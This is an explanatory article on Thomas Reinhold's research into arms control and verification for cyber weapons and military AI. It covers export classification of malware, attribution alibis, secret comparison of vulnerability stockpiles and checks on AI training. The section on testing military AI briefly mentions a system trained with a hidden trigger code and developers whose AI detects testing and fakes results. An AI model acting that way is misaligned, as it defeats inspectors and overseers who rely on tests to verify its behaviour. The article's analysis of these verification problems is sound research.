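# Thomas Reinhold on arms control and verification for cyber and military AI

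## Reinhold's career and the difficulty of arms control for software

Thomas Reinhold is a German computer scientist who studies arms control for cyberspace and military artificial intelligence. Arms control means agreements between states to limit, reduce or ban weapons or their use, to make war less likely or less destructive. Such agreements have covered missiles, tanks and poison gas. Reinhold asks whether they could also cover software, and in particular whether one state could check that another was keeping its promises. He works at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) and has co-written much of his research with Christian Reuter, who leads the group Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC) at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

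### Career

Reinhold studied computer science and psychology in Chemnitz, according to *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)*, his profile page at the Darmstadt group PEASEC. Most of the later dates come from his PRIF staff page, *Dr Thomas Reinhold*. From 2010 to 2018 he was a non-resident fellow at IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. From 2015 to 2017 he led the "Cyberpeace" campaign of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. From 2017 to 2021 he sat on the research advisory group of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international expert body. He began a doctorate under Reuter in 2018 and defended it in September 2023. That year he also joined CNTR, a research cluster on arms control in the natural and technical sciences that PRIF runs jointly with PEASEC.

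Reinhold's thesis, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), collects twelve co-authored publications. He criticizes earlier research on cyber arms control for coming mostly from political science and so producing nothing applicable to actual hardware and software. He proposes three technical designs, for classifying cyber weapons, reducing stockpiles of security flaws and showing that a state took no part in an attack. He also runs the blog cyber-peace.org and contributed to a 2022 article on teaching "peace informatics". Reuter (2024), in *Cyber War und Cyber Peace*, includes cyber war, cyber peace and cyber arms control in that subject.

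Reinhold's teaching rests on his view that computer scientists are responsible for finding technical ways to keep cyberspace peaceful. In the association's magazine, FIfF-Kommunikation (2021), he argued that they have this responsibility because people made every part of cyberspace and computer scientists write its "natural laws." For example, civilians need anonymity online, but states could rebuild their military networks, which already work under special rules, so that any access to a foreign network leaves a trail. In the thesis he concedes that deliberately restricting what a technology can do goes against engineers' habits. His argument is sound insofar as computer scientists know how to redesign a network, but they can't order an army to adopt the redesign, and Reinhold's own interviews with experts suggest that this is much of the difficulty.

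### How states limit weapons

Arms control does not always require disarmament. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) point out in their textbook chapter *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* that a treaty may even set ceilings above what both sides own, if the ceilings calm fears of a secret build-up. By contrast, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in force from 1988, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their missiles of certain ranges, along with the launchers, by a fixed date. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States and Russia withdrew.

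Verification means checking, by counting, measuring or inspecting, whether a state keeps to an agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from a dedicated organisation in The Hague visit plants, count equipment and take samples, which they must handle and analyse according to an annex to the treaty. In 2023 the organisation reported that states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The older convention on biological weapons has no such inspection system. Reinhold and Reuter judge its monitoring insufficient, and an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001.

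A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as exchanging information, that lowers mistrust between states without limiting weapons. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a forum for both Cold War blocs, introduced the idea. Governments explained their military doctrines to each other and set up channels for communicating in a crisis. Some Cold War talks dealt only with securing weapons and their sites. Ideological enemies could agree on this because every government wants to protect its population from accidents with its own arsenal.

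These tools all respond to the security dilemma. When a state arms to defend itself, its neighbour can see the weapons but not the intention behind them, so the neighbour arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Reinhold and Reuter describe much the same pattern using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's term "double contingency", which means that each side has to act on guesses about the other.

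Governments have less evidence for judging each other's weapons in cyberspace. A cyber weapon is software made or used to cause harm through computer systems, though experts disagree about what counts as one. There is no accepted way to measure its destructive power, as there is for a missile's range and payload, so governments prepare for the worst case. Secrecy makes this worse. Many cyber weapons depend on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in hardware or software, and an exploit, which is the code or method that takes advantage of it. If the flaw is not publicly known, using the exploit reveals it, which is why Reinhold and Reuter speak of a "one-shot weapon". A state that displayed its best exploits to impress or reassure a rival, as armies do when they parade tanks, would lose the use of them.

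### Why the usual checks fail for software

In a companion chapter, *Verification in Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) reduce established verification to four methods: locating things, counting them, measuring a property against an agreed threshold, and tracing their trade. At least three of these do not work for software.

Counting weapons is the first arms control method to fail for software, because anyone can copy a program perfectly, at almost no cost and without leaving reliable traces. If a state deletes a hundred copies of an attack tool while inspectors watch, the inspectors still can't tell whether another copy exists on a backup drive or in a country that never signed the treaty. Limits on numbers are therefore meaningless, and so is supervised destruction, which is central to the missile and chemical weapons treaties.

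Software cannot be located the way a missile can, because it is not a self-contained physical object. Reinhold and Reuter grant that the data sits on some storage device, but a cloud service may split a file across several machines and move the parts around. Even an inspector at the right computer could miss the data, since encryption software can create hidden volumes, storage areas that look like free space to anyone without the password.

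Trade in software is difficult to trace because the same program can be dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Security staff use penetration-testing tools to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, and intruders can use the same tools, so finding one during an inspection does not prove a violation. States have still tried export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on sensitive goods, added "intrusion software" to its list. Critics objected that strict enforcement would hamper legitimate security research, and each member still decides how to apply the rule.

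Two more difficulties affect all four methods. Attackers keep adapting their code to new targets, so a treaty that defines forbidden software by its technical features quickly goes out of date. Arms control treaties also bind only states, while private companies own most of the networks and hold most of the knowledge about flaws and attacks. Inspectors would depend on telecommunications and security firms that took no part in the negotiations.

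Arms control has faced some of these problems before. Chemicals are also dual use and made by private firms, yet inspectors manage to check chemical plants. The main new problems are that software can be copied and that an attacker needs little to start.

### The interviews with ten experts

Reinhold and Reuter tested this picture against the views of people in the field, working with Helene Pleil, whom ESMT Berlin (2024) describes as a research associate at its Digital Society Institute. For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) interviewed ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland in December 2021 and January 2022. The experts included arms control or cybersecurity researchers and people involved in making policy. The online interviews followed a flexible guide based on the existing literature. The team then sorted passages from the transcripts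 by theme, using thirteen themes taken from the literature beforehand and six added along the way.

They found five obstacles:

- **No agreed definition of a cyber weapon.** More than half of the experts raised this. One rejected the term altogether: "It's just a script."
- **Dual use**, including the overlap between tools for attack, defence and espionage.
- **Verification**, for the reasons above.
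- **Constant technical change and the role of the private sector.** Experts working in political institutions were the main ones to bring up private firms.
- **Lack of political will.** Governments are still finding out what cyber tools can do for them and don't want to give up an advantage.

Political obstacles and missing definitions came up far more often than the rest. In the appendix that Reinhold and colleagues published with the study, one expert discussing verification said that a military chemical programme needs hundreds or thousands of tons of agent, while for a cyber programme "it could literally be one laptop".

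These obstacles reinforce one another. Without a definition, nobody can say what inspectors should look for. Dual use makes both definition and inspection hard, because the same code can serve opposite purposes. A conclusive inspection would have to reach deep into a state's systems, including its defences, and governments fear that inspectors would use the visit to spy. But the same governments would distrust a treaty without inspections, since a rival could sign it and cheat. Some of the apparent lack of political will is therefore a sensible reaction to the lack of verification, though a government that values its cyber tools for espionage would want to keep them even if verification were perfect.

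The study also divides the obstacles into structural ones, which come from the nature of cyberspace, and procedural ones, which appear once states try to put an agreement into practice. This division rests largely on which question the experts were answering when they mentioned a problem. They named definitions and political will when asked about the main challenges, and verification and dual use when asked about implementation. Their answers are weak evidence of where a problem comes from, because dual use is inherent in software even though the experts raised it under implementation.

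Reinhold and colleagues conclude that states should regulate conduct rather than technology, for instance by banning certain uses of cyber tools. This approach borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines a chemical weapon by the purpose of its use. It would avoid the problems of the missing definition and the pace of change, but it would require reliable attribution (establishing who carried out a cyberattack). Reinhold and colleagues are fairly hopeful about attribution, which many experts thought nearly insoluble around 2010, because it has since become routine work.

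The study draws on ten interviews and does not claim to represent expert opinion in general. All ten experts came from the Global North, no second person coded the transcripts, and the interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The field is also so small that some interviewees had written some of the literature behind the labels, which makes the close match between the literature and the experts less impressive. Most interviewees had a background in political science. Reinhold reprints the study in his thesis and warns that this may have reproduced "techno-pessimistic perspectives". The warning matters because the study concludes that no technological regulation of cyberspace will work, whereas Reinhold looks for workable technical measures in his other research.

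### Measuring the infrastructure instead

Of the four verification methods, one is left: measuring something against a threshold. Reinhold and Reuter stop looking for the software and turn to the buildings and machines that run it. They propose five features that inspectors could record from outside the computer systems:

- the total power supply of a site, and its current consumption;
- the capacity of its cooling systems, and the heat it currently produces;
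- its network bandwidth, and the current flow of data;
- the number of its connections to outside networks, and how much they can carry;
- the number of staff it needs for maintenance.

These features are physical and hard to disguise. Data centre operators already log most of the technical values, so verifying a treaty would require little new equipment beyond a way to prevent tampering with the logs. Reinhold and Reuter exclude processing power and storage capacity because inspectors would need direct access to every machine to measure them.

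Readings taken over months or years could show that a state was setting up a new facility or greatly expanding an old one, but a single reading would show little. Reinhold and Reuter cite a 2013 report by the security company Mandiant on Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, which Mandiant held responsible for break-ins at many American companies. Mandiant already suspected the unit from other evidence, and its analysts strengthened their conclusion by checking, among other things, network capacity near the suspected site. (Reinhold and Reuter place the site in Beijing; Mandiant's report placed it in Shanghai.)

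The figures alone indicate a site's capacity but not its purpose, since a hall full of servers draws the same power whether it forecasts the weather or prepares an attack. Reinhold and Reuter also admit that some of their parameters are "mere generic values". The method works better for large targets. If one laptop is enough to write a cyber weapon, power meters will detect the growth of a big military cyber command but not a small team. Thresholds also become outdated, because a site held to 10 kilowatts will compute far more within the same limit after several years of better chips.

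To learn what a facility is doing, inspectors would have to look at its traffic. Reinhold and Reuter suggest starting with metadata, which gives the sender, recipient, size and time of each transmission. Monitoring could also show that a site uses anonymisation services such as Tor, which hide where a connection comes from, but not where the hidden connections lead. It could detect attacks on publicly known flaws by comparing traffic with existing databases. Exploits for unknown flaws would go undetected at first. Inspectors could search the stored logs again once a flaw became public, but that may take years. Reinhold and Reuter cite a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that put the average life of such exploits at 6.9 years.

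Traffic records reveal much more about what a system is used for than electricity bills do, so governments will be much slower to share them. The records can expose intelligence work and private communications as well as forbidden attacks. Reinhold and Reuter propose shortening the stored addresses so that they identify a network but not a single device. This protects individuals but still shows one state's inspectors which networks another state's networks communicate with. Figures on power, cooling and staff reveal little, so states might exchange them voluntarily as a confidence-building measure long before agreeing on a ban that the figures could be used to verify.

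## Three technical measures against cyber escalation

Power meters and traffic logs can indicate the size of a state's cyber forces, but a government in a crisis usually has narrower questions, such as whether a program is a weapon or whether the state it suspects carried out an attack. In his 2023 thesis, Reinhold addresses such questions with three technical designs, which were all still proposals at the time.

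### Deciding whether a program is a weapon

Most definitions of a cyber weapon depend on the attacker's intent or the resulting damage. Such definitions don't help an export control office, which has to decide before anyone uses the program. In a 2021 paper, Reinhold and Reuter therefore looked for features that officials could check in the source code, compiled program and technical documents that a company submits when it applies for an export licence.

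The examiner answers yes, no, partially or unknown for each of sixteen features. Some concern the code, such as whether the developers tailored it to one target's flaws, whether operators can steer it after release, and whether it has a kill switch that stops it spreading. Others concern the project behind it, such as whether the developers had a test facility.

These answers feed into seven indicators:

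- how the program spreads;
- how independently it operates;
- how far people can control or stop it;
- what supporting infrastructure it needs;
- how good its means of breaking in are;
- what its payload, the part that does the damage, can do directly;
- what unintended effects it may have.

Each indicator is a scale. The scale for spreading ranges from a route tailored for a chosen target to random infection. There is no total score or cut-off. Reinhold and Reuter leave the judgment to the authorities and expect states to set different thresholds.

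They tried the model on three pieces of malware, using published forensic reports in place of licence documents. For the final verdict they adapted a definition from the Tallinn Manual, a study of international law that independent experts wrote for a NATO-affiliated centre. Under this definition a cyber weapon has the technical capability to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

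- **Stuxnet**, discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It compared the industrial controllers it found with a built-in list and released its payload only on a match. Reinhold and Reuter classify it as a cyber weapon.
- **TRITON**, also known as TRISIS, turned up in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Its operators controlled it by hand and could tamper with the system that shuts the plant down in an emergency. It also counts as a cyber weapon.
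- **Emotet**, first detected in 2014, spread through mass phishing emails and exploited flaws that were already public. Its operators sold access to infected computers. Reinhold and Reuter call it "digital vandalism" and not a cyber weapon.

The definition doesn't justify excluding Emotet. Reinhold and Reuter accept that Emotet could cause damage, but they exclude it because it lacked a chosen target and close human control, neither of which the definition mentions. They think the same probably applies to NotPetya, malware that sabotaged computers in Ukrainian ministries and in companies around the world in 2017. A treaty based on this model would restrict careful attackers but not indiscriminate ones, which is a strange result for anyone trying to protect civilians.

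Reinhold and Reuter rightly describe the three cases as an illustration and not a validation, since all three programs already had a reputation. Some of the sixteen features are also hard to find in code. One is whether the developers were working towards strategic goals, and judging this requires the guesswork about intentions that the model was meant to avoid. The procedure depends on the developer handing over the code. A company that wants a licence will do so, but a military laboratory building tools for its own army never has to apply for one. The model is therefore more useful for export control than for disarmament.

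### An alibi for an accused state

The attack on the Saudi plant also shows the problem the second design is meant to solve. Investigators blamed Iran. Press reports suggested that Saudi Arabia feared another attempt and had to decide quickly how to respond, while the two countries had had little official contact since an attack on the Saudi embassy in Tehran in 2016. Reinhold and Reuter point out that several other states had the skills to carry out the attack on the plant. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the malware, so retaliation against Iran might well have hit the wrong country.

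Attribution is slow because attackers route their connections through computers in other countries, and investigators need local cooperation to trace each step back. In a full 2023 paper, which followed a first version in 2018, Reinhold and Reuter instead ask how an innocent state could show that it was not involved.

They propose that the state log metadata for each connection between its military and intelligence networks and the outside internet. The log, kept at the outermost gateway servers, would record the connection's start and end, the network at the other end, the amount of data and, where possible, the kind of application. Ordinary security systems already collect most of this, and the state could shorten the addresses, as in the traffic monitoring proposed for inspections.

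The gateway adds a cryptographic signature to each new log entry in a continuous chain, so any later change to an entry can be detected. The same log includes the recording rules, or a digital fingerprint of them, so an accuser can check whether someone had set the gateway to ignore certain addresses. The state has to keep the records for longer than attacks usually go unnoticed. Reinhold and Reuter cite Mandiant's estimates that this took an average of 146 days worldwide in 2016 and 56 days in 2019.

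Suppose that state B suffers an attack from a computer in neutral state D, and suspects state A. B asks A and D for their records from that period. B, or a neutral body such as a UN institution, then searches A's records for connections to B or to the computer in D that match the attack in time and volume. If the search finds none, A has an alibi.

The alibi covers only the networks that A monitors. A government can use hackers with no official ties to it, or a rented server abroad, and Reinhold and Reuter concede that this has no technical solution. They don't want to monitor civilian networks as well, because that would amount to mass surveillance. They argue that cyber operations often take years of planning and continuous contact with the target, so some trace will probably reach a monitored network. This is plausible for a long espionage campaign but less so for a single attack by a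 contractor.

A clean record is weaker evidence of innocence the more often a guilty state would have one too. Suppose B is 60 percent sure that A did it, and an innocent A would always have a clean record. If a guilty A could keep its attack off the monitored networks eight times out of ten, a clean record lowers B's suspicion only to about 55 percent, compared with 23 percent if A could do so only two times out of ten. Longer routes weaken the evidence further, because an attacker in A who goes through a fourth country before reaching D leaves no connection to D in A's records, and B has no reason to ask about the fourth country.

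State A could also keep incomplete records, for instance by leaving out a gateway. Reinhold and Reuter answer that B can compare A's records with its own and see any connection A left out. That works for direct connections, which a skilled attacker avoids. They also suggest trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that protect a program from tampering. But in *EXTRUST*, published the same year, Reinhold, Kuehn, Reuter and colleagues (2023) reject this hardware for dealings between states, because each state would have to trust the country that makes the chips. The alibi therefore depends on reputation, because other governments will stop believing a state's records if they catch it cheating.

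States would join voluntarily, out of fear of being falsely accused. Reinhold and Reuter argue that even a single state could adopt the system to signal restraint. But records that clear a state of one attack may reveal another that it did commit. Shortening the addresses hides some of this but weakens the alibi. The states with the most active hackers, which are the most likely to need an alibi, would therefore be the least likely to open their records. Reinhold and Reuter offer the system as "food-for-thought" and list building a working prototype as a next step.

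### Why states hoard vulnerabilities

Governments keep secret stocks of software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. In *Wannacry About the Tragedy of the Commons?* (2018), Schulze and Reinhold use game theory to try to explain why. Matthias Schulze, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, supplied the theory, and Reinhold applied it to software flaws.

Their example is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) allegedly used for more than five years before a group called the Shadow Brokers stole it. The NSA learned of the theft and warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and many users still had not installed the patch. In May, the WannaCry malware used the exploit to infect about 230,000 systems in more than 150 countries, and British hospitals had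 to cancel thousands of appointments and operations. The NotPetya malware used it in June, at an estimated cost of $892 million, and its victims included American companies.

Schulze and Reinhold treat hoarding as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. A state that finds a flaw can disclose it to the maker or keep it. The table lists state 1's payoff first and state 2's second, and higher is better.

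| | State 2 discloses | State 2 hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 discloses** | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
| **State 1 hoards** | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

If state 2 discloses, state 1 gets 3 by hoarding and 2 by disclosing. If state 2 hoards, state 1 gets 1 by hoarding and 0 by disclosing. Hoarding is better in both cases, so both states hoard and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by disclosing.

The result depends entirely on the order of payoffs that Schulze and Reinhold assume, and the dilemma best fits large intelligence powers. A country whose hospitals and factories all run on the flawed software may value the repair more than the chance to spy. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) likewise observes that a state more concerned with defense than offense might disclose a flaw.

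Repeating the game can help, because each state can then punish the other for hoarding software flaws. But a state has to notice the hoarding first, which is very hard when stocks are secret. Schulze and Reinhold's proposals include legal limits on how long a state may keep a flaw, an international fund to buy up flaws on the market, and a minimum rule that a state must warn the software's maker if someone steals its stock. The time limit would need verification, which again raises the problem of inspecting software.

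### Comparing stockpiles in secret

ExTRUST, the third design, avoids inspection. Reinhold and colleagues focus on flaws that several states already have in their stockpiles. Such a flaw gives no state an exclusive advantage, because a rival may also use it or report it to the maker. A state that knew a flaw was shared would therefore lose less by disclosing it. The paper doesn't measure how much stockpiles overlap, but there is reason to expect that they do to some extent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* explains that sellers offer cheaper, non-exclusive exploits to several clients.

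States first need a way to describe the same flaw identically without consulting each other. Philipp Kuehn's identifier combines the type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the faulty function in the code. A hash function then turns this description into a fixed-length string from which nobody can directly calculate the original.

Reinhold and colleagues first built a prototype on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can alter. Each state would store its hashes there and look for matches. But every member has a full copy, so it can guess likely descriptions, hash them and compare the results without anyone noticing. The paper estimates 2⁸¹ possible identifiers, but gives only 28 bits, or about 268 million possibilities, when it discusses this attack. The lower figure matches the number of combinations without the function name, and an ordinary computer could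 try them all in minutes. The higher figure overstates the protection, because an attacker can often read the real function names in the software.

The final version, which the cryptographers Daniel Günther and Thomas Schneider developed, uses multi-party computation. This lets several parties calculate a result from their secret inputs while learning nothing beyond the result, as if a trusted outsider had done the work. The parties express the comparison as a circuit of simple logical operations and evaluate it jointly on protected data:

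1. The states determine the size of the largest stock. Smaller stocks get random dummy entries, which hides their size.
2. Each state attaches two random keys to every entry, one meaning "shared" and the other "not shared", and sorts its list.
3. The circuit checks the sorting and merges the lists, so that identical entries end up next to each other.
4. For each entry that matches a neighbour, the circuit releases the "shared" key. For the rest it releases only the other key.
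5. The circuit shuffles the keys and shows them to everyone. Only the state that created a key knows which flaw it belongs to.

If three states hold the stocks {A, B, C}, {B, D} and {B, C, E}, the second adds one dummy, so the merged list has nine entries: A, B, B, B, C, C, D, E and the dummy. The first state learns that B and C are shared and A is not, the second that B is shared and D is not, and the third that B and C are shared and E is not. The second state never learns that C exists, and the first isn't told who else holds C. If the states then report B and C to the makers, they keep only A, D and E.

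The system can do little about flaws that only one state knows about. It would have flagged EternalBlue only if another participating state had also entered it.

Reinhold and colleagues estimated these running times, in minutes:

| Largest stock | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flaws | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 flaws | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 flaws | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

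The longest run takes just over eight hours, fast enough for a weekly check. The times come from running a random circuit on five servers, with the same number of resource-intensive operations as the ExTRUST circuit, rather than from the ExTRUST circuit itself. The work required rises with the square of the number of states. A larger group of states could pass the work to a few servers, but would then have to trust their operators not to conspire.

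The cryptography protects an honest state even if all the others cheat during the calculation. They can't read or copy its entries, and they can't swap in a different circuit unnoticed. But no cryptography can check whether an entry is true. A state could enter a guess about a particular function in a particular product and learn from a match where to look for a flaw that someone else has found. Reinhold and colleagues discuss this as a weakness of the blockchain version. Multi-party computation only slows the guessing, because each attempt needs a joint run.

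The identifier can also fail when nobody cheats. Two experts may describe the same flaw differently, and the system then misses the match. If two different flaws get the same description, a state may give up an exploit that nobody else had. Reinhold and colleagues consider the second error much worse because it would discourage states from taking part. They leave open whether experts working separately would produce matching identifiers.

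States have a reason to enter real flaws, because entering a flaw is the only way to learn whether another state also knows about it. If the cryptography works, a flaw that only one state knows about, such as A, stays secret, and the state loses nothing by entering it. Still, a cautious agency will probably hold back its best exploits, because it would lose a great deal if the system failed and nobody can check that its list is complete.

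A match doesn't oblige anyone to disclose the flaw. In Schulze and Reinhold's game, it removes much of the reason hoarding has a payoff of 3, because the hoarder's advantage is no longer exclusive. That reasoning fits two rivals who spy on each other, but two allies who both use the flaw against an outsider could keep it secret. Schulze and Reinhold also observe that attackers tend to use exploits before they expire. A match is a sign that an exploit may expire soon, so some states might respond by using it at once.

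## Controlling and verifying military AI by its components

An examiner can find the list of machines Stuxnet was built to attack by reading its code, but a system that recognises tanks in drone footage contains no such list. Its developers train it on examples, and what it learns is spread across a huge set of numbers, called parameters, that nobody can read like a program. In *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*, Reinhold and his PRIF colleague Niklas Schörnig (2022) collect studies of what this means for arms control. The book takes up an argument that Allan Din made in 1987, when AI mostly meant programs with hand-written rules: military AI could cause accidental wars, but it could also help inspectors. Schörnig develops the second point in PRIF's *AI for arms control* (2022), which treats AI as a possible successor to the satellites and sensors that inspectors already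 use. Reinhold's chapter in the book, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, is about how states could limit AI itself.

### Four components to limit

Reinhold divides a military AI system into four components, each of which a treaty could limit separately:

- **Training data** are the examples from which the system learns. States could restrict data for recognising human combatants.
- **Classifiers**, in Reinhold's usage, represent the training goal, meaning what developers teach the system to tell apart. (Engineers usually use the word for a whole trained system that sorts inputs into categories.) A treaty could let a system detect people but not judge whether they are combatants.
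- **The model** is the trained system that results. A limit here applies to behaviour, meaning which outputs the system may produce for which inputs.
- **The effector** is the part that does the physical or digital damage, such as a missile. A limit here could keep AI away from certain weapons, however well it performs.

Physical effectors, such as missiles, are the easiest components to fit into existing arms control because inspectors can find and count them. But the connection between an AI model and a missile launcher is often software, which a state could add after the inspectors leave.

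The limit on classifiers only makes sense together with a limit on the effector, because whether it protects anyone depends on who decides to fire. When a soldier decides, a system that only marks people leaves the judgment to them. But if the weapon fires on its own, it is more dangerous when it can't tell soldiers from civilians. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that some governments, including India, Japan and Singapore, have argued in UN talks that identifying targets is necessary to meet the legal duty to spare civilians.

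Reinhold's example is a system that may tag tanks as targets, but not when they are near people. A treaty would first have to define "near" and exclude the tank's own crew. If it forbade tagging a tank within 50 metres of a visible person, the system would have to detect people to comply, so its training data would have to include pictures of them. The treaty therefore could not ban such pictures outright. It would have to ban the label "combatant" and allow the label "person", but a state that lawfully owns the pictures could add the banned label in secret.

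### Checking how a system was trained

Reinhold's first idea for verification is to repeat the training. Inspectors train a clean model on the data a state has declared, then run it and the state's model on the same images. If the state's model tags tanks in a crowd and the clean one doesn't, the state probably used other data or another training goal.

Training is not exactly repeatable, however. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out that two honest runs from different random starting values produce different but equally valid parameters. Reinhold avoids part of this problem by comparing outputs instead of parameters, but outputs vary too. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), the same model can give slightly different results for the same input on different chips, and these differences can add up during training until the finished models behave differently. Inspectors would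 have to pay to train several clean models to learn how much they normally differ, and a small violation could still go undetected within that variation.

Matching outputs don't prove compliance either. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, points out that tests of a model's final behaviour can't establish that the developer followed the declared process. A state could add forbidden images and still match the clean model on every image the inspectors chose.

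Newer proposals monitor the training itself. In the method of Nguyen and colleagues, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and records a cryptographic fingerprint of each version. The verifier picks short segments of the training at random and reruns them. Rerunning a short segment gives almost the same result because its starting point and the order of its data are fixed. If a developer forged a share *s* of the segments, *k* random checks catch at least one forgery with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Checking 29 segments gives a 95 percent chance of catching a forgery if a tenth of the segments are forged, but only about 25 percent if a hundredth are, in which case reaching 95 percent takes about 300 checks.

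That difference matters for weapons because a state might add a forbidden skill in a short final stretch of training. The method is also no cheaper than Reinhold's. Verification cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as one retraining, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method only on very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, come closer to what a limit on training data requires. They log every training step so that a verifier can check whether a particular sample was or was not used. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With logging, training a model at the top of that range took at most 1.19 times as long. Inspectors could use such a log to check for a known collection of combatant images, but not for images they have never seen.

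The logging has to start when training starts, so it can't cover models that armies already own. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge or take apart the disguised program that signs the log, which is a fair assumption about a university laboratory but a risky one about a state with an intelligence service. Even a perfect log doesn't show that the logged model is the one inside the drone. Inspectors could check this by comparing fingerprints, but only if the army lets them open the drone.

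Governments are collecting and sharing the data that Reinhold suggests restricting. In August 2026 Ukraine agreed to give Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform with millions of battlefield images, including images of infantry (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). Another dataset, for NATO and Ukrainian users, gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage (Zavadska, *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, 2026). Russia's defence ministry says that over 40 organisations have joined its own similar platform, according to the state outlet Sputnik (*Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI*, 2026).

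A ban would require these governments to give up something they are investing in during a war. Still, the British arrangement shows that a state can control access to training data. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) explains that up to 12 firms may train models on the Ukrainian platform without the data leaving it. A host that controls access this way could also record who trained what, and inspectors could ask for those records. However, the host could still copy the data for its own secret use.

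### Testing what a system does

Inspectors could also test the finished system instead of examining its training, using inputs designed to expose forbidden behaviour. For Reinhold's tank rule, they would prepare images of tanks with people 10, 49 and 51 metres away, people half hidden by trees, and people at night in infrared. The system violates the rule if it tags any tank with a person inside the limit.

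Suppose, for illustration, that the system passes 1,000 independent tests without a violation. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 0.3 percent. Inspectors can then be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent, but only for images of the kind they tested. They would learn little from summer images about how the system performs in snow, and frames from one video would not count as independent tests.

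Even an error rate of 0.3 percent can mean many violations. Antoniuk reports that systems trained on the Ukrainian data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month. If each feed showed one tank near people, that rate would mean about 300 violations a month. Inspectors would need about 30,000 images without a failure to lower the bound to 0.01 percent.

The calculation also assumes that nobody planned the failures, and tests are much better at finding accidental failures than deliberate cheating. A state could train its system to drop the restriction when an operator enters a code or a certain mark appears in the picture, and random test images would almost never contain the mark. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that dishonest developers might recognise when someone is testing their AI and fake the results, though this may be difficult.

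Reinhold hopes that explainable AI could help here by showing which parts of an input led to an output. It might reveal that the system holds back near crowds only because crowds usually have parked cars nearby, in which case it would fail to hold back near a crowd in an open field. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, are less optimistic. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they judge that efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks can't yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

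They compare this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No such physical signal distinguishes a model that obeys the tank rule from one that breaks it.

Reinhold also suggests detecting from a system's outputs whether it uses AI at all. This would matter if a treaty banned AI from a type of weapon and a state denied using any. Unusual reaction times or errors might be clues, but a state could hide them by slowing the system down or passing its decisions through a human operator. Detection would also help little with a treaty that permits some AI, such as the tank rule, because finding AI would not prove a violation.

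Reinhold also suggests training one AI to check another, for example by learning the difference between permitted and forbidden behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues tried a small version of this on training records, using an AI checker trained on the verifier's own run. The statistical checks caught strong tampering, but forged records that replayed genuine statistics looked as normal as honest ones, and only rerunning segments of the training run exposed them. Although the test did not involve weapons, it is a reason to use an AI checker alongside other checks. Both governments would also have to trust the checker, and neither is likely to accept one that the other trained.

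### Secrecy and dual use

Reinhold names dual use, secrecy and undetectable cheating as obstacles to his own scheme. Dual use affects the data and classifiers most. A rescue team, a car or a weapon can use the same system to detect people. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that armies can use models built for logistics or surveillance in targeting.

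Secrecy limits the better checks more than the weaker ones. Training data reveal what an army's sensors can see and which enemy equipment it has studied. Test results are just as sensitive, because a rival could learn how to fool the system from a list of images on which it fails. Fujimoto and Benz propose that states agree in advance which of a system's parameters, code, training data and logs they will open to shared inspection, using methods that protect the rest. Their proposal largely overlaps with Reinhold's scheme but usefully adds logs. But it doesn't solve the problem of copies, because a state can show inspectors a compliant model and keep another one on a disk.

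### Models bought from companies and models that keep learning

Reinhold's scheme fits a system that an army trains for one task on a known set of data. Many newer systems are different. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to build military applications on the companies' general-purpose models. The companies trained these models for no particular military purpose, on data that the army may never have seen. A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of categories, so an operator can ask it in plain words to look for armed men.

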